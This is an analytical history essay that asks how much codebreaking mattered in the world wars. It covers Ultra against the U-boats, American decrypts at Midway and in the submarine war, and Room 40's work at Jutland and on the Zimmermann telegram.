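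By March there were about 70 U-boats in the area, twice as many as in December, and Hinsley thinks this made it impossible to route every convoy around them. The Allies had to fight the U-boats instead. Long-range aircraft now covered the middle of the ocean, which had been out of their reach. Escorts had better radar and could take bearings on the radio signals of U-boats shadowing them. Extra groups of warships, some with small aircraft carriers, reinforced convoys under threat. Land-based aircraft sank 30 of the 60 U-boats lost from February to May, surface ships sank 27 and carrier aircraft three. Ultra helped the Allies send these forces where they were needed, but the sinkings still depended on having the ships and aircraft.

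When the U-boats returned in September, the B-Dienst could read almost no Allied messages, and the Allies were soon reading nearly all of the U-boats' messages. Compared with late 1942, the area each U-boat effectively searched fell by about a third. The number of ships sunk per convoy found fell much further, from 3.3 to 0.9. Codebreaking mainly affects whether U-boats find a convoy, while escorts and aircraft mainly affect how many ships they sink once they find it. These effects overlap, because air patrols also made searching harder and decrypts also guided the escorts. Even so, the larger fall in sinkings suggests that the stronger defences did more than Ultra to make the convoys safe.

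Ultra was probably more useful that summer, when American carrier groups hunted U-boats in the mid-Atlantic. Between June and mid-September, a U-boat whose whereabouts the Allies had recently learned from a decrypt had a 2% chance of being sunk on any given day, compared with 0.6% for the others. But the sample includes only 15 sinkings, five of them after such a decrypt. The carrier groups also sank seven U-boats in July, when decrypts arrived too late to help. They could still recognise a likely refuelling point from the amount of radio traffic, a pattern they had learned from earlier decrypts.

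Shipbuilding limited what either side's codebreakers could achieve. American yards delivered nearly 1,900 merchant ships in 1943, more than four times the number that Oehlen estimates Ultra saved in two and a half years. If the ships Ultra saved had been sunk, their cargoes would have been harder to replace than the ships themselves, and nothing could have replaced the roughly 6,700 sailors who would have died.

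### Did Ultra shorten the war?

Hinsley argued that Ultra shortened the war, but his estimates of how much varied a great deal. Langhorne reports that Hinsley thought the war would certainly have lasted one year longer without Ultra, and perhaps two. In his 1992 lecture, Hinsley suggested that the invasion of Normandy might have slipped from 1944 to 1946. In a talk at Cambridge in 1993, he raised his estimate to at least two years and probably four, with no new evidence to justify the increase.

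Hinsley's argument starts in North Africa, where Bletchley Park read the main keys of Rommel's army from June 1942 with an average delay of about a day. He agreed with Auchinleck that without this intelligence Rommel would have taken Egypt that summer. Losing Egypt would have meant losing Malta too. Clearing North Africa and reopening the Mediterranean would then have taken the Allies at least another year, until the summer of 1944 or later, and they would have had to postpone the Normandy landings.

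If the Allies had bypassed the Mediterranean and invaded France directly, they would still have needed control of the Atlantic. Hinsley credits rerouting with saving about 350 ships in the second half of 1941, when Britain had few escorts and not enough merchant ships. He thinks that without the rerouting, and without Ultra's help in 1943, the Allies would have beaten the U-boats too late to invade in 1944.

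Before the Normandy landings, the Allies had identified and located the 58 German divisions in the west with only two important mistakes. One was their failure to expect a good infantry division on the coast, and that division delayed the advance from Omaha and Gold beaches. Hinsley thought that with more such surprises the invasion would have failed, or the Allies would not have risked it. By 1945 Germany would also have had stronger coastal defences, more jet aircraft and a new type of U-boat.

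Each part is plausible, but the delays can't simply be added together. As with the Soviet bomb, the slowest necessary step set the date, so a year's delay in the Mediterranean could have run at the same time as a year's delay in the Atlantic. The Allies would also have reacted, and heavier losses might have persuaded them to release long-range bombers sooner. A few dozen of these were enough to close the gap in Atlantic air cover.

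The figure for 1941 is also open to question. That June the Admiralty stopped letting ships slower than 15 knots sail alone, which also reduced losses, and Germany later moved 21 U-boats to the Mediterranean. Oehlen's monthly figures show no dramatic fall in sinkings after Bletchley Park first broke the U-boat cipher.

In North Africa, Ultra partly made up for a German intelligence success. Until the end of June 1942, Rommel received decrypts of the American military attaché's reports from Cairo, which told him a great deal about the British army. If neither side had broken the other's ciphers, he might not have got so close to Cairo. Before the Normandy landings, Hinsley's own account shows, agents, the French resistance and air photographs revealed the growing German defences before Ultra did, and led the Allies to enlarge their invasion plan in January 1944.

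The longer estimates also depend on nothing else ending the war first. Hinsley raised the questions of the Red Army and the atomic bomb but said that nobody could answer them. Yet a four-year delay is very unlikely, because the Soviet Union was already winning on the Eastern Front by the end of 1943 and the United States had atomic bombs by August 1945. In his 2015 book *The Secret War*, Max Hastings rejects Hinsley's claim, arguing that Ultra served mainly the British and Americans, while the Soviet Union did most to defeat Germany.

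John Ferris, who wrote the authorised history of GCHQ, Bletchley Park's successor, also thinks the public overrates Bletchley. The BBC's *Bletchley Park’s contribution to WW2 'over-rated'* quotes him as saying that it was not a war winner, though he considers its role important. According to The National's *Bletchley Park’s contribution to Britain’s Second World War effort ‘overstated’*, he thinks German codebreaking was better than Britain's in the early years of the war. Hinsley would have accepted that Bletchley was not a war winner. He said that the U-boats would not have defeated Britain, but would have caused serious shortages and "put another year on the war".

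That lowest estimate is the easiest to defend, and even a year may be too long. Ultra probably changed when Germany was defeated and how heavy the losses were, but not who won. The date could still have affected the postwar strategic balance. In May 1945 American and British troops held western Germany. If they had landed in France a year later, the Red Army might have reached western Germany first.

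## American codebreaking against Japan at Midway and in the submarine war

In the Pacific, the Americans used decrypts mainly to find Japanese ships, whereas in the Atlantic decrypts did the most good by keeping convoys away from U-boats. The Americans found ships this way with great effect at the Battle of Midway in June 1942, and then hundreds of times in a submarine campaign against Japanese shipping that lasted until 1945.

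### How JN-25 worked

American codebreakers read much of Japan's diplomatic traffic before Pearl Harbor, but very little of its naval traffic. The Japanese navy's main system, which the Americans called JN-25, combined a code with a cipher. According to Weadon's *The Battle of Midway*, the codebook had about 45,000 five-digit groups, each standing for a word or phrase. The sender disguised each group by adding a number from a second book, the additive table, and the receiver used the same table to subtract it.

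Clerks added each digit separately and ignored anything carried, so 7 + 5 gave 2. In this invented example, two clerks happen to use the same additive:

| | First message | Second message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code group | 47621 | 11352 |
| Additive | 83910 | 83910 |
| Group sent | 20531 | 94262 |

Subtracting the second transmitted group from the first in the same way gives 36379, the same result as subtracting the original code groups, because the additive cancels out. With enough messages that shared additives, codebreakers could compare the underlying code groups, work out the additives and start guessing what the most common groups meant. The Japanese navy sent so many messages that its clerks had to reuse the table constantly.

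Before Pearl Harbor the Americans could read only 10 to 15% of the code. On 26 May 1942 Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, reported that his stations were picking up 60% of the possible messages and decoding 40% of those, or about a quarter of the traffic (Parker 2017, *A Priceless Advantage*, a National Security Agency history). Even the decoded messages had large gaps. According to Small Wars Journal, only about one-eighth of an average message was readable. Analysts filled in some of the rest by studying which ships and headquarters were exchanging messages.

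Japan changed its cipher at the end of May, which made new messages unreadable. It had planned the change for 1 April but had trouble distributing the new books. If it had kept to that schedule, Nimitz would probably have learned very little about Midway.

### The target called AF

By early May, Joseph Rochefort's codebreaking unit at Pearl Harbor knew that a large operation was coming against a target the Japanese called "AF" in their messages. As early as 7 March, American codebreakers in the Philippines had matched AF to Midway, two small islands about 1,200 miles northwest of Pearl Harbor. Rochefort agreed, partly because Japan seemed to use designators beginning with A for American territory.

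Officers in Washington were less sure. Some thought that AF meant Samoa, Hawaii or the American west coast, and the navy's codebreaking office suspected that it wasn't a place at all. War planners under Rear Admiral Richmond Turner expected the Japanese fleet to attack towards Australia, New Caledonia and Fiji in mid-June. In a related dispute about who commanded Japan's northern forces, Turner told the head of the codebreaking office that all its centres were to assume Turner was right.

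NSA's *Water Shortage* (2021) traces the solution to a conversation between Rochefort and Jasper Holmes, an analyst in the unit. Pearl Harbor used an undersea cable, which the Japanese could not intercept, to tell the garrison on Midway to complain by uncoded radio that it was running out of fresh water. On 22 May the American station in Melbourne published a decrypt in which Japanese intelligence reported that AF had only enough water for two weeks. (Parker found no direct evidence of the order to Midway, but the decrypt itself survives.)

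Parker's chronology shows that Nimitz had mostly decided on his plans before this trick, although the usual story is that he made them afterward. By 16 May both Nimitz and Admiral Ernest King, the head of the navy, expected an attack on Midway, and that day Nimitz ordered the carriers Enterprise and Hornet back from the South Pacific. The decrypt about the water settled the argument in Washington. On 25 May Rochefort's unit broke the separate cipher that Japan used for dates, and predicted attacks on the Aleutian Islands on 3 June and on Midway on 4 June.

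Nimitz sent more aircraft to Midway and placed his carriers northeast of the island, where they could surprise the Japanese from the side. Japanese aircraft had damaged the Yorktown in the Coral Sea in early May, and he had it patched up in a few days. Parshall (2022), in *What WAS Nimitz Thinking?*, reports that Nimitz was willing to send two carriers against as many as five if the Yorktown wasn't ready.

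This was a lot of trust to put in partly decoded messages. General Delos Emmons, the army commander in Hawaii, warned Nimitz to plan for what the Japanese could do, which included attacking Oahu, rather than what they seemed to intend. In response, Nimitz assigned an officer to argue against his own intelligence staff. Rear Admiral Robert Theobald, who commanded the American ships off Alaska, received the same intelligence and thought it was a Japanese trick. He kept his main force 400 miles south of Kodiak, too far away to interfere when the Japanese bombed Dutch Harbor on the predicted day.

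### What the decrypts did not decide

*Battle of Midway* (Cox, 2017) gives these figures for the forces that actually met. Most of the figures come from *Shattered Sword*, Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully's 2005 history, which relies heavily on Japanese sources.

| | Japan | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carriers | 4 | 3 |
| Aircraft | 248 | 233 on carriers and 127 on Midway |
| Escorts | 20 | 25 |
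| Ships lost | 4 carriers and a heavy cruiser | 1 carrier and a destroyer |
| Killed | More than 3,000 | 307 |

Japan sent more than 200 ships and submarines on the whole operation, but most were too far away to help. It lost four carriers and every aircraft on them, though most of the pilots survived. Only 110 Japanese airmen died, so Midway did not destroy Japan's trained pilots, contrary to popular belief. The carriers were much harder to replace than the airmen who died.

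From the decrypts, Nimitz knew the target, the date, the general direction of the attack and nearly all the ships in the carrier force. His intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, combined this with weather reports and his knowledge of Japanese habits to forecast where patrol aircraft would first see the carriers. His forecast of 175 nautical miles from Midway, on a bearing of 325 degrees, at 6:00 on 4 June, was very nearly right.

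The Americans also missed important information, including that Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, the Japanese commander, was leading a fleet of battleships several hundred miles behind his carriers. One decrypt indicated that the Japanese would launch their aircraft 50 miles from Midway, but they launched from about 150 miles away.

On the morning of the battle, the American attack went badly at first. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Victory—Barely* explains that Rear Admiral Raymond Spruance launched early and at almost maximum range, hoping to catch the Japanese while they were recovering the planes that had bombed Midway. All of the Hornet's dive-bombers failed to find the enemy. The three carriers' 41 torpedo bombers found the Japanese but scored no hits, and only six returned.

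The Enterprise's dive-bombers found the Japanese carriers by following a destroyer that had stayed behind to attack an American submarine and was hurrying to catch up. By coincidence, they arrived at the same time as the Yorktown's dive-bombers, which had taken off more than an hour later. Within minutes the two groups had crippled three carriers. Cox estimates that the Japanese were more than 45 minutes from launching a counter-attack, not five as early accounts claimed. The fourth carrier, Hiryu, crippled the Yorktown before American dive-bombers hit Hiryu that afternoon.

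Japanese mistakes helped the Americans at Midway. American aircraft spotted the Japanese carriers at 5:52, but Japanese search planes did not report an American carrier until 8:20. By then Vice Admiral Chuichi Nagumo, who commanded the Japanese carriers, had ordered his reserve aircraft rearmed for a second attack on Midway. Japanese radio analysts had noticed that 72 of 180 messages from Pearl Harbor were marked urgent, and suspected that American ships were at sea. Yamamoto did not tell Nagumo, either because he wanted to keep radio silence or because he assumed Nagumo had heard it from Tokyo. In a war game before the battle, the officer playing the Americans had done roughly what Nimitz later did, but the umpire had ruled it impossible.

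*Was the Battle of Midway Won or Lost?* (Wirtz, 2026) credits intelligence with getting the American fleet into position and blames Japanese decisions for much of what followed. For example, Japan sent two carriers to the Aleutians that it could have brought to Midway.

### How lucky were the Americans?

Bongers and Torres (2017), in *Revisiting the Battle of Midway*, tried to measure the role of luck with a "salvo model", which treats a carrier battle as an exchange of large air strikes. Its basic formula is:

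> carriers lost = (attackers that arrive − attackers stopped) × hits per remaining attacker × carriers lost per hit

For the Japanese this gives (135 − 69) × 0.197 × 0.308 = 4 carriers lost, and for the Americans (28 − 16) × 0.417 × 0.2 = 1. Bongers and Torres then ran 100,000 simulations with randomly varied rates, and Japan lost all four carriers in about half of them.

Bongers and Torres also varied the circumstances of the battle. If the Hornet's dive-bombers had found their targets, Japan would on average have lost all four carriers in the first attack and the Americans practically none. With a fifth carrier, Japan would have lost an average of 2.7 carriers and the United States 1.5. Even in the scenario most favourable to Japan, where it discovered the American carriers early, it lost three carriers and the Americans two. They conclude that Japan had almost no chance of winning.

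That is too confident. They took the rates from the battle itself, so the formula was bound to give the historical result, and they assumed that this result was about average. If the Americans were very lucky, the model overstates their chances. The small random changes also leave out the biggest risk, that a whole group of aircraft would fail to find the enemy. The Enterprise's dive-bombers hit two of the first three carriers. If they had turned back, Japan would have had three carriers left for its counter-attack instead of one. Armstrong and Powell's *A Stochastic Salvo Model Analysis of the Battle of the Coral Sea* applied a similar model to the earlier battle and found that the same forces could have produced a wide range of results.

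### Midway without the decrypts

All of these simulations keep the American carriers near Midway, where they probably wouldn't have been without the decrypts. General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, said that American forces would otherwise have been "3,000 miles out of place".

After codebreaking, the next-best source of warning was air patrols. On 3 June, a plane from Midway saw Japanese ships about 700 miles away. A carrier at 25 knots needs nearly two days to get from Pearl Harbor to Midway. Even if all three American carriers had been in port, they would have arrived after the first attack, and the Japanese fleet would have been expecting them. Two of the three would probably still have been in the South Pacific.

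Nimitz had also used decrypts to send carriers to the Battle of the Coral Sea in May. There the Americans damaged one large Japanese carrier and destroyed so many of another's aircraft that neither could go to Midway. Without any decrypts that spring, Japan might have had six carriers at Midway instead of four. WW2DB quotes Parshall as saying that with all six at either battle, the Japanese "probably would not have lost".

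Without the decrypts, there would most likely have been no ambush on 4 June, and the four Japanese carriers would most likely have survived the month. Japan might still have failed to capture Midway, since Parshall and Tully doubt that its landing force was strong enough, though some of the defenders were there only because of the decrypts. The decrypts were therefore decisive in the battle, although they did not make victory certain.

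### The war after an American defeat

If the United States had lost all three of its carriers at Midway and Japan had lost none, the United States would have had three carriers left against six large Japanese ones. This is based on Elder's count of five American carriers remaining after the real battle, in which one was lost. The United States could not have replaced the lost carriers quickly. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the Yorktown had taken about four years from contract to commissioning, which was considered fast.

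At the time of Midway, the United States already had thirteen more carriers under construction. By the end of 1943 it had commissioned seven large carriers of the new Essex class and nine light ones. Japan's next large purpose-built carrier, Taiho, entered service only in March 1944, and an American submarine sank it in its first battle. A Japanese victory at Midway would therefore have given Japan superiority at sea for a year or perhaps eighteen months.

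In that time, Japan could have pursued its plan to take New Caledonia, Fiji and Samoa and cut Australia off from the United States, and the Americans could hardly have landed on Guadalcanal in August 1942. But Japan still could not have reached the American shipyards. An economic analysis quoted by Borepatch (2013) calls Midway a "non-event" in macroeconomic terms and notes that the United States slowed its carrier programme in late 1944 and could have finished more ships if it had needed them.

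Cox objects that after a defeat President Roosevelt would have struggled to keep to his unpopular policy of beating Germany first. That seems right, and it could have delayed the war in Europe. Cox also imagines Germany having time to build an atomic bomb, which is much less likely because the German project never got a reactor working.

The American atomic bomb would also have limited how long the Pacific war lasted. The bombers that attacked Hiroshima and Nagasaki flew from the Mariana Islands, which the Americans captured in the summer of 1944. If they had captured the islands a year later, the war might have lasted into late 1945 or 1946. The United States would very probably still have won, so the decrypts before Midway changed when the war ended and how heavy the losses were.

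### How convoy positions reached the submarines

American submarines did their damage more slowly. Japan depended on ships for its oil and many other raw materials, but in 1942 the submarines often searched large areas of ocean and found nothing.

The Japanese radioed each convoy's planned route, including its expected noon position each day, to coordinate with escorts and the ports along the way. They used a fairly simple four-digit system that the Americans called the "maru code", after the word at the end of most Japanese merchant ships' names. The Americans began regularly getting convoy routes from it around the start of 1943. That April, codebreakers also broke into the Japanese army's code for water transport, which revealed what many ships were carrying.

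Noon positions were forecasts of where a convoy would be, whereas the positions that U-boats reported were soon out of date. A convoy travelling at 8 knots covers about 190 nautical miles a day, but if it kept to its schedule, the Americans knew where it would be two days later. In that time a submarine could travel more than 500 nautical miles on the surface at 12 knots and wait for the convoy.

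Vice Admiral Charles Lockwood commanded the Pacific Fleet's submarines from February 1943. In *Communication Intelligence against the Japanese in World War II* (1947), he describes a private telephone line between the intelligence centre and the submarine operations office. The operations staff passed on Japanese ships' routes in special codes that only submarines carried, so that even other American ships could not tell what kind of information the submarines were getting. According to an account quoted in Station HYPO's *Silent Victory Beneath the Waves* (2026), submarines sometimes reported a sinking only hours after a decrypt. At times every submarine on patrol in the central Pacific was attacking on the basis of decrypts.

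### Torpedoes that did not explode

Finding a convoy was not much use when the torpedoes failed. The main American torpedo, the Mark 14, had three faults, and each made the next harder to notice. It ran about ten feet too deep, which the navy corrected in the summer of 1942. Its magnetic exploder, meant to go off underneath a ship, often went off early or not at all. In June 1943, Nimitz ordered his submarines to disable it. Crews then discovered that the contact exploder tended to jam when a torpedo hit a ship squarely, and they did not have a reliable fix until that autumn.

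At Midway, the submarine Nautilus fired four torpedoes at the burning carrier Kaga, and all of them malfunctioned. One hit the ship and broke up without exploding, and Japanese sailors in the water used part of it as a float.

On average, a submarine sinks the number of ships it finds multiplied by its chance of sinking each one. If decrypts let it find eight ships on a patrol instead of four, and it sinks one in eight, the decrypts add an average of half a sinking per patrol. If better torpedoes raise the chance to one in four, the same decrypts add a whole sinking. Repairing the torpedoes therefore made the codebreaking more valuable. The codebreakers also helped with the repair, since Lockwood says that months of decrypts revealed that the magnetic exploder was not working properly.

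### How much shipping the decrypts sank

After the war, the Joint Army-Navy Assessment Committee (JANAC) checked American claims against Japanese records. It credited US submarines with sinking 1,113 merchant ships totaling about 4.8 million tons, far less than the submariners had claimed but still roughly 60% of the merchant tonnage that American forces sank. The Naval Submarine League gives the example of the submarine Barb, whose captain reported sinking one cargo ship and damaging another on 10 November 1943. According to decrypts, at most one of them had been damaged.

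Lockwood estimated that decrypts led submarines to "probably" half of the merchant ships they sank. Nobody can check this estimate properly, because submarines had to destroy the messages that contained decrypts. Lockwood was writing to the navy's communications chief to argue against cutting the codebreakers' work in peacetime, so he had a reason to overstate their contribution.

He adds that sinkings rose and fell almost exactly with the supply of decrypts. Both would have risen during the war anyway, though, as the navy got more submarines and better torpedoes. Clay Blair's 1975 history *Silent Victory* gives approximate totals for each year, including warships:

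| Year | Patrols | Ships sunk | Tons sunk | Ships per patrol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1942 | 350 | 180 | 725,000 | 0.5 |
| 1943 | 350 | 335 | 1.5 million | 1.0 |
| 1944 | 520 | 603 | 2.7 million | 1.2 |

Sinkings nearly doubled from 1942 to 1943, while the number of patrols stayed the same. The arrival of the convoy decrypts could explain this, but so could better torpedoes and the replacement of cautious captains. Oleson (2024) mentions captains' fear of Japanese destroyers and aircraft among the early problems. The increase in sinkings in 1944 came more from extra patrols than from better results per patrol.

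Even if Lockwood's figure of half is correct, the decrypts may have added less than half of the total, because a submarine without one would have patrolled a strait or a harbour entrance and found targets there. If it had sunk half as many ships that way as it did with decrypts, the decrypts added a quarter of the total.

On that assumption, without the decrypts from January 1943 onwards, the submarines would have sunk about 3.9 million tons by the end of 1944 instead of 4.9 million. They actually reached 3.9 million in about August 1944, so the campaign would have been nearly five months behind. If the decrypts did add half, it would have been about nine months behind. Lockwood similarly concluded that without the decrypts, the submarines' work would have been more difficult and costly, and their final success "greatly delayed".

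### A single battle and a steady gain

The decrypts before Midway mattered far more than any convoy route, but their value depended on many things going right within a few weeks. Most of that value could have been lost if Japan had changed its cipher earlier, a different admiral had been in command, or the Enterprise's dive-bombers had taken a wrong turn. In the submarine war, a missed convoy or a few weeks without decrypts meant losing only a few weeks' extra sinkings, and good and bad luck tended to balance out over more than a thousand ships.

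Codebreaking brought a steadier, more reliable gain in the submarine war than at Midway, but that gain also depended on the Americans continuing to build submarines, train crews and fix torpedoes. They lost 52 submarines in the war. They also had to keep reading the codes for years without the Japanese realising it, whereas at Midway Japan had no time to adapt once the attack began.

The two advantages also reinforced each other. By June 1944 Japan had rebuilt its carrier force and could send nine carriers to defend the Marianas. But its oil imports had fallen by about half, and the fleet had been waiting near Singapore to be close to its fuel. Many of its pilots went into the battle with too little training, partly because they had lacked the fuel to practise.

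## British naval codebreaking and the Zimmermann telegram

Codebreakers helped set up ambushes at sea long before Midway. In the First World War, Room 40, the British Admiralty's codebreaking office, repeatedly warned the Royal Navy that German warships were about to sail. Its most famous decrypt was a diplomatic telegram from the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann. The telegram became important only because the British gave it to the United States.

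### Three codebooks in four months

Britain had almost no codebreakers in August 1914. By early December, a run of luck had given Room 40, the Admiralty's codebreaking unit, the German navy's three main codebooks. The unit was named after its office in the Old Admiralty Building.

| Codebook | Main users | How the British obtained it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SKM | The main fleet | The cruiser Magdeburg ran aground off Estonia in August. The Russians found the book and gave Britain a copy in October |
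| HVB | Merchant ships, small warships, U-boats and airships | Australians seized it from the steamer Hobart in August, and it reached London in late October |
| VB | Admirals and naval attachés abroad | A British trawler hauled it up off the Dutch coast |

Australians disguised as quarantine inspectors boarded the Hobart and, according to Naval Gazing (2022), caught the captain trying to get rid of his secret papers.

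Room 40 could read a large share of German naval wireless traffic for most of the war, and it could take bearings on signals that it couldn't read. The Naval Historical Society of Australia claims that by November 1914 the British were intercepting all of this traffic and passing decoded orders to the fleet. That is too strong, because the Germans disguised many of their code groups with a cipher whose key changed, as the Japanese navy did later, and they eventually replaced all three codebooks.

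### Dogger Bank and Jutland

In December 1914, decrypts revealed that German battlecruisers, fast ships with heavy guns, were about to sail, but not that the main fleet would follow them. The battlecruisers raided Hartlepool, Scarborough and Whitby, killing more than 100 civilians. The Admiralty sent ships to catch the raiders on their way home, but the raiders escaped in bad weather. 1914-1918-online's *Room 40* describes the raid as a failure of detection, which is a little harsh given the warning from the decrypts.

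Room 40 gave a better warning on 23 January 1915, when it learned that German battlecruisers would sail that evening for the Dogger Bank, a fishing ground in the North Sea. By dawn Vice Admiral David Beatty was there with five battlecruisers, facing three German ones and a slower cruiser, the Blücher. Shellfire then disabled Beatty's flagship and its radio, so he gave his orders by flag. His captains misread them and all attacked the Blücher, which was already crippled, letting the more valuable battlecruisers escape.

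At Jutland, on 31 May 1916, the Admiralty failed to pass intelligence properly to the fleet, whereas at Dogger Bank the commander had received it and the failure came afterwards. To protect the source, the Admiralty showed decrypts to very few officers. Room 40 was supposed to decode and translate, and the operations staff decided what to tell the fleet.

This worked at first. Decrypts showed that the German fleet was preparing to sail, and Admiral John Jellicoe, who commanded the British Grand Fleet, sailed first. Around noon on the 31st, Captain Thomas Jackson of the operations staff asked Room 40 for the location of call sign DK, which belonged to the German commander, Reinhard Scheer. Room 40 correctly placed it at the German fleet's home port. Its staff knew that Scheer left this call sign ashore and used a different one at sea, but Jackson did not ask what the location meant. The Admiralty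 told Jellicoe that the German flagship was still in port. About four hours later, Beatty met the German fleet at sea.

After that, Jellicoe had good reason to doubt what the Admiralty told him. That night it sent him the German fleet's course, which pointed towards Horns Reef, off Denmark, but he didn't believe it. The Admiralty failed to pass on another decrypt, in which Scheer asked for airships to scout Horns Reef at dawn. It would probably have convinced Jellicoe. Scheer crossed behind the British fleet in the dark and got home.

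In *The art and science of intelligence in war*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, the historian Hew Strachan blames Jellicoe's lost chance at a "decisive" victory at Jutland on the fear of sending him raw intercepts. On the scale used for the earlier cases, this was an unused advantage. A second day's fighting could have destroyed much of the German fleet, though Britain kept control of the North Sea and its blockade of Germany anyway. The Operational Intelligence Centre, which rerouted convoys in the Second World War, combined codebreaking and plotting partly because of what had happened at Jutland.

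### The telegram and its route

In January 1917 Germany decided to begin unrestricted submarine warfare, which meant sinking merchant ships, including neutral ones, without warning. This was likely to bring the United States into the war, so Zimmermann looked for an ally that could keep American troops and supplies at home.

In his telegram, Zimmermann told the German minister in Mexico to offer an alliance if the United States entered the war. Germany would provide generous financial support and agree to Mexico reconquering Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. Mexico's president, Venustiano Carranza, was also to invite Japan to change sides. Rinke (2014), in *Zimmermann Telegram*, describes earlier secret German-Mexican talks in 1915 and 1916, in which the Mexicans at one point suggested action against the United States. But Carranza rejected the offer because war with the United States would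 have been suicidal.

After Britain cut Germany's Atlantic cables in 1914, President Woodrow Wilson let German diplomats send coded messages through American embassies so that they could discuss peace. *The Zimmermann Telegram*, an article in the National Security Agency's journal *Cryptologic Quarterly*, includes a translation of the later German inquiry that traces the telegram's route. On 16 January the American ambassador in Berlin accepted the coded text. When he asked about its contents, German officials told him that it dealt with the Allies' reply to Wilson and contained instructions for their ambassador, Count Bernstorff. The telegram went through Copenhagen to Washington, where the State Department delivered it to the German embassy on 19 January. The German mission in Mexico did not have the new code, so the embassy put the telegram into an older one and sent it on by commercial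 telegraph the same day.

The line from Copenhagen to Washington ran through Britain. By 17 January Room 40 had a copy of the telegram and had read part of it. The message was in code 0075, which the Germans had introduced only six months earlier and the codebreakers had only partly worked out. They could read the plan for submarine warfare and the proposal to Mexico but, by most accounts, not the offer of American territory.

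*The Secret History of the Zimmermann Telegram* recounts how Captain Reginald Hall, the director of naval intelligence, kept the telegram from the Foreign Office for weeks. He told the codebreaker Nigel de Grey that it was "possibly the biggest thing of the war". Publishing it could reveal to the Germans that their code was unsafe, and to the Americans that Britain was intercepting their diplomatic cables. It might also be unnecessary. Germany announced the submarine campaign on 31 January, Wilson broke off diplomatic relations on 3 February, and the British hoped he would go further without their help.

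### Hiding the source from two governments

Wilson did not go further, and Hall needed a copy he could safely show. A contact in the Mexico City telegraph office supplied the version that Bernstorff's embassy had sent to Mexico. It was in code 13040, which German missions in Latin America had used since about 1907 and which Room 40 could read almost completely. By about 19 February the codebreakers had nearly the whole text. The Mexican copy also carried the date and heading added in Washington, so if the Americans published it, the Germans would look for a leak in the Americas.

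On 23 February Arthur Balfour, the British foreign secretary, formally gave the telegram to the American ambassador, Walter Hines Page. The next day Page told Washington, in *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Page) to the Secretary of State*, that the British had obtained the German code early in the war and that their copies of the telegrams "were bought in Mexico". He gave this as the reason for the five-week delay. The British had bought a copy there, but they had first read the message in London, from an American cable. They asked Page to keep the source secret but did not object to publication of the telegram.

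The Associated Press distributed the story, and newspapers printed it on 1 March. Many Americans thought the telegram was a British forgery. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Page)*, the State Department complained that members of Congress were trying to discredit it, and asked whether someone at the embassy could personally decode the original, which the department had got from the Washington telegraph office. Edward Bell, an embassy official, decoded it in London with help from the Admiralty, so Wilson's government could truthfully say it had obtained and deciphered the message itself.

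The State Department also wanted the codebook. British officials told Page that it would be useless to the Americans because the Germans always used it with variations that only one or two experts understood. The German inquiry later found that the embassy had sent the telegram in code 13040 with no secret key, so the excuse was false for this message at least.

A determined sceptic could still have dismissed Bell's decoding by supposing that the British had invented a codebook to fit the message. Zimmermann himself removed that doubt on 3 March by publicly admitting that the telegram was genuine. He defended it again in the German parliament on 29 March.

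The British deception worked on the Germans too. Their investigators noticed that the published text had the date of the Washington-to-Mexico version, as Hall had intended. They thought it unlikely that anyone had broken 13040, because the published text had no gaps, even at "Arizona", which the embassy had needed four code groups to spell out. They also found that the embassy had kept its codes in an old cabinet with a worn combination lock that nobody had reset since 1902. They concluded that a traitor was responsible.

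### How a published secret can matter

In the other naval cases, a decrypt was useful only while the enemy did not know about it. The Zimmermann telegram was of little military use to Britain because Britain did not need to prepare for a Mexican attack on Texas. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Remembering the Zimmermann Telegram and the U.S. Entry Into World War I* says Germany's offer to Mexico "would have meant nothing if it had remained secret". The telegram could affect the strategic balance only by changing a decision in Washington.

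That decision was worth a great deal. American entry gave the Allies credit within weeks, and by November 1918 it had brought about two million soldiers to France. The value of disclosing a secret to a third state is roughly:

> (chance it joins with disclosure − chance without) × gain if it joins − cost of any damage to the source

The telegram's effect on the war depends on how close the United States already was to joining. Suppose a third state's entry would raise one side's chance of victory from 50% to 80%. If publishing a secret raises the chance of entry from 40% to 70%, publication adds 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percentage points, to the chance of victory. If the state was already 95% likely to join and publication raises that to 98%, the gain is less than 1 point.

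A third state must also believe the secret it is given, which is harder when the source is a government that wants its help. Britain would have had the same motive to circulate a forgery, so Hall spent most of his effort after the decryption making the telegram believable without exposing Room 40. Zimmermann's admission that the telegram was genuine did more for its credibility than anything Hall could have done.

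### Did it bring the United States into the war?

Barbara Tuchman's *The Zimmermann Telegram* (1958) popularized the traditional account. Tuchman argued that the telegram ended Americans' belief that they could stay out of the war, and turned people in the West and Midwest who had cared little about ships in the Atlantic against Germany. She accepted that Germany would eventually have provoked the United States in some other way, but thought a longer delay might have forced the Allies to negotiate.

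Thomas Boghardt's 2012 book *The Zimmermann Telegram* used documents that Tuchman did not have and followed the reaction in the press and Congress. Ehrman (2013), reviewing it under the same title for the CIA's journal, reports Boghardt's finding that the uproar was brief and changed few minds about whether to fight. The main question in March was how to respond to the submarines, which were the reason Wilson asked for war. Nofi's review, also titled *The Zimmermann Telegram*, adds that Boghardt still considers the telegram an important contributing factor.

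The order of events mostly supports Boghardt:

| Date in 1917 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 24 February | Wilson learns of the telegram |
| 26 February | Wilson asks Congress for authority to arm merchant ships |
| 1 March | Newspapers print the telegram, and the House approves arming ships by 403 to 13 |
| 4 March | A small group of senators blocks the bill by talking until the session ends |
| 16–18 March | U-boats sink three American merchant ships, killing 15 people on one of them |
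| 20 March | Wilson's cabinet unanimously favours war |
| 2 April | Wilson asks Congress to declare war |
| 6 April | The United States declares war on Germany |

The telegram may have added to the huge majority on 1 March, but three days later it had not persuaded the senators who mattered. Wilson waited more than five weeks after reading it to ask for war, but his cabinet agreed on war two days after news of the sinkings arrived. He began his speech to Congress with the submarines and mentioned the telegram in only one sentence, as evidence that Germany meant to stir up enemies "at our very doors".

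Congress also voted for war by wide margins, 82 to 6 in the Senate and 373 to 50 in the House. To defeat the declaration in the House, 162 of the members who voted yes would have had to vote no. There were no opinion polls in 1917, so nobody can say how many members the telegram swayed, but it is hard to believe it swayed that many when submarines were sinking American ships.

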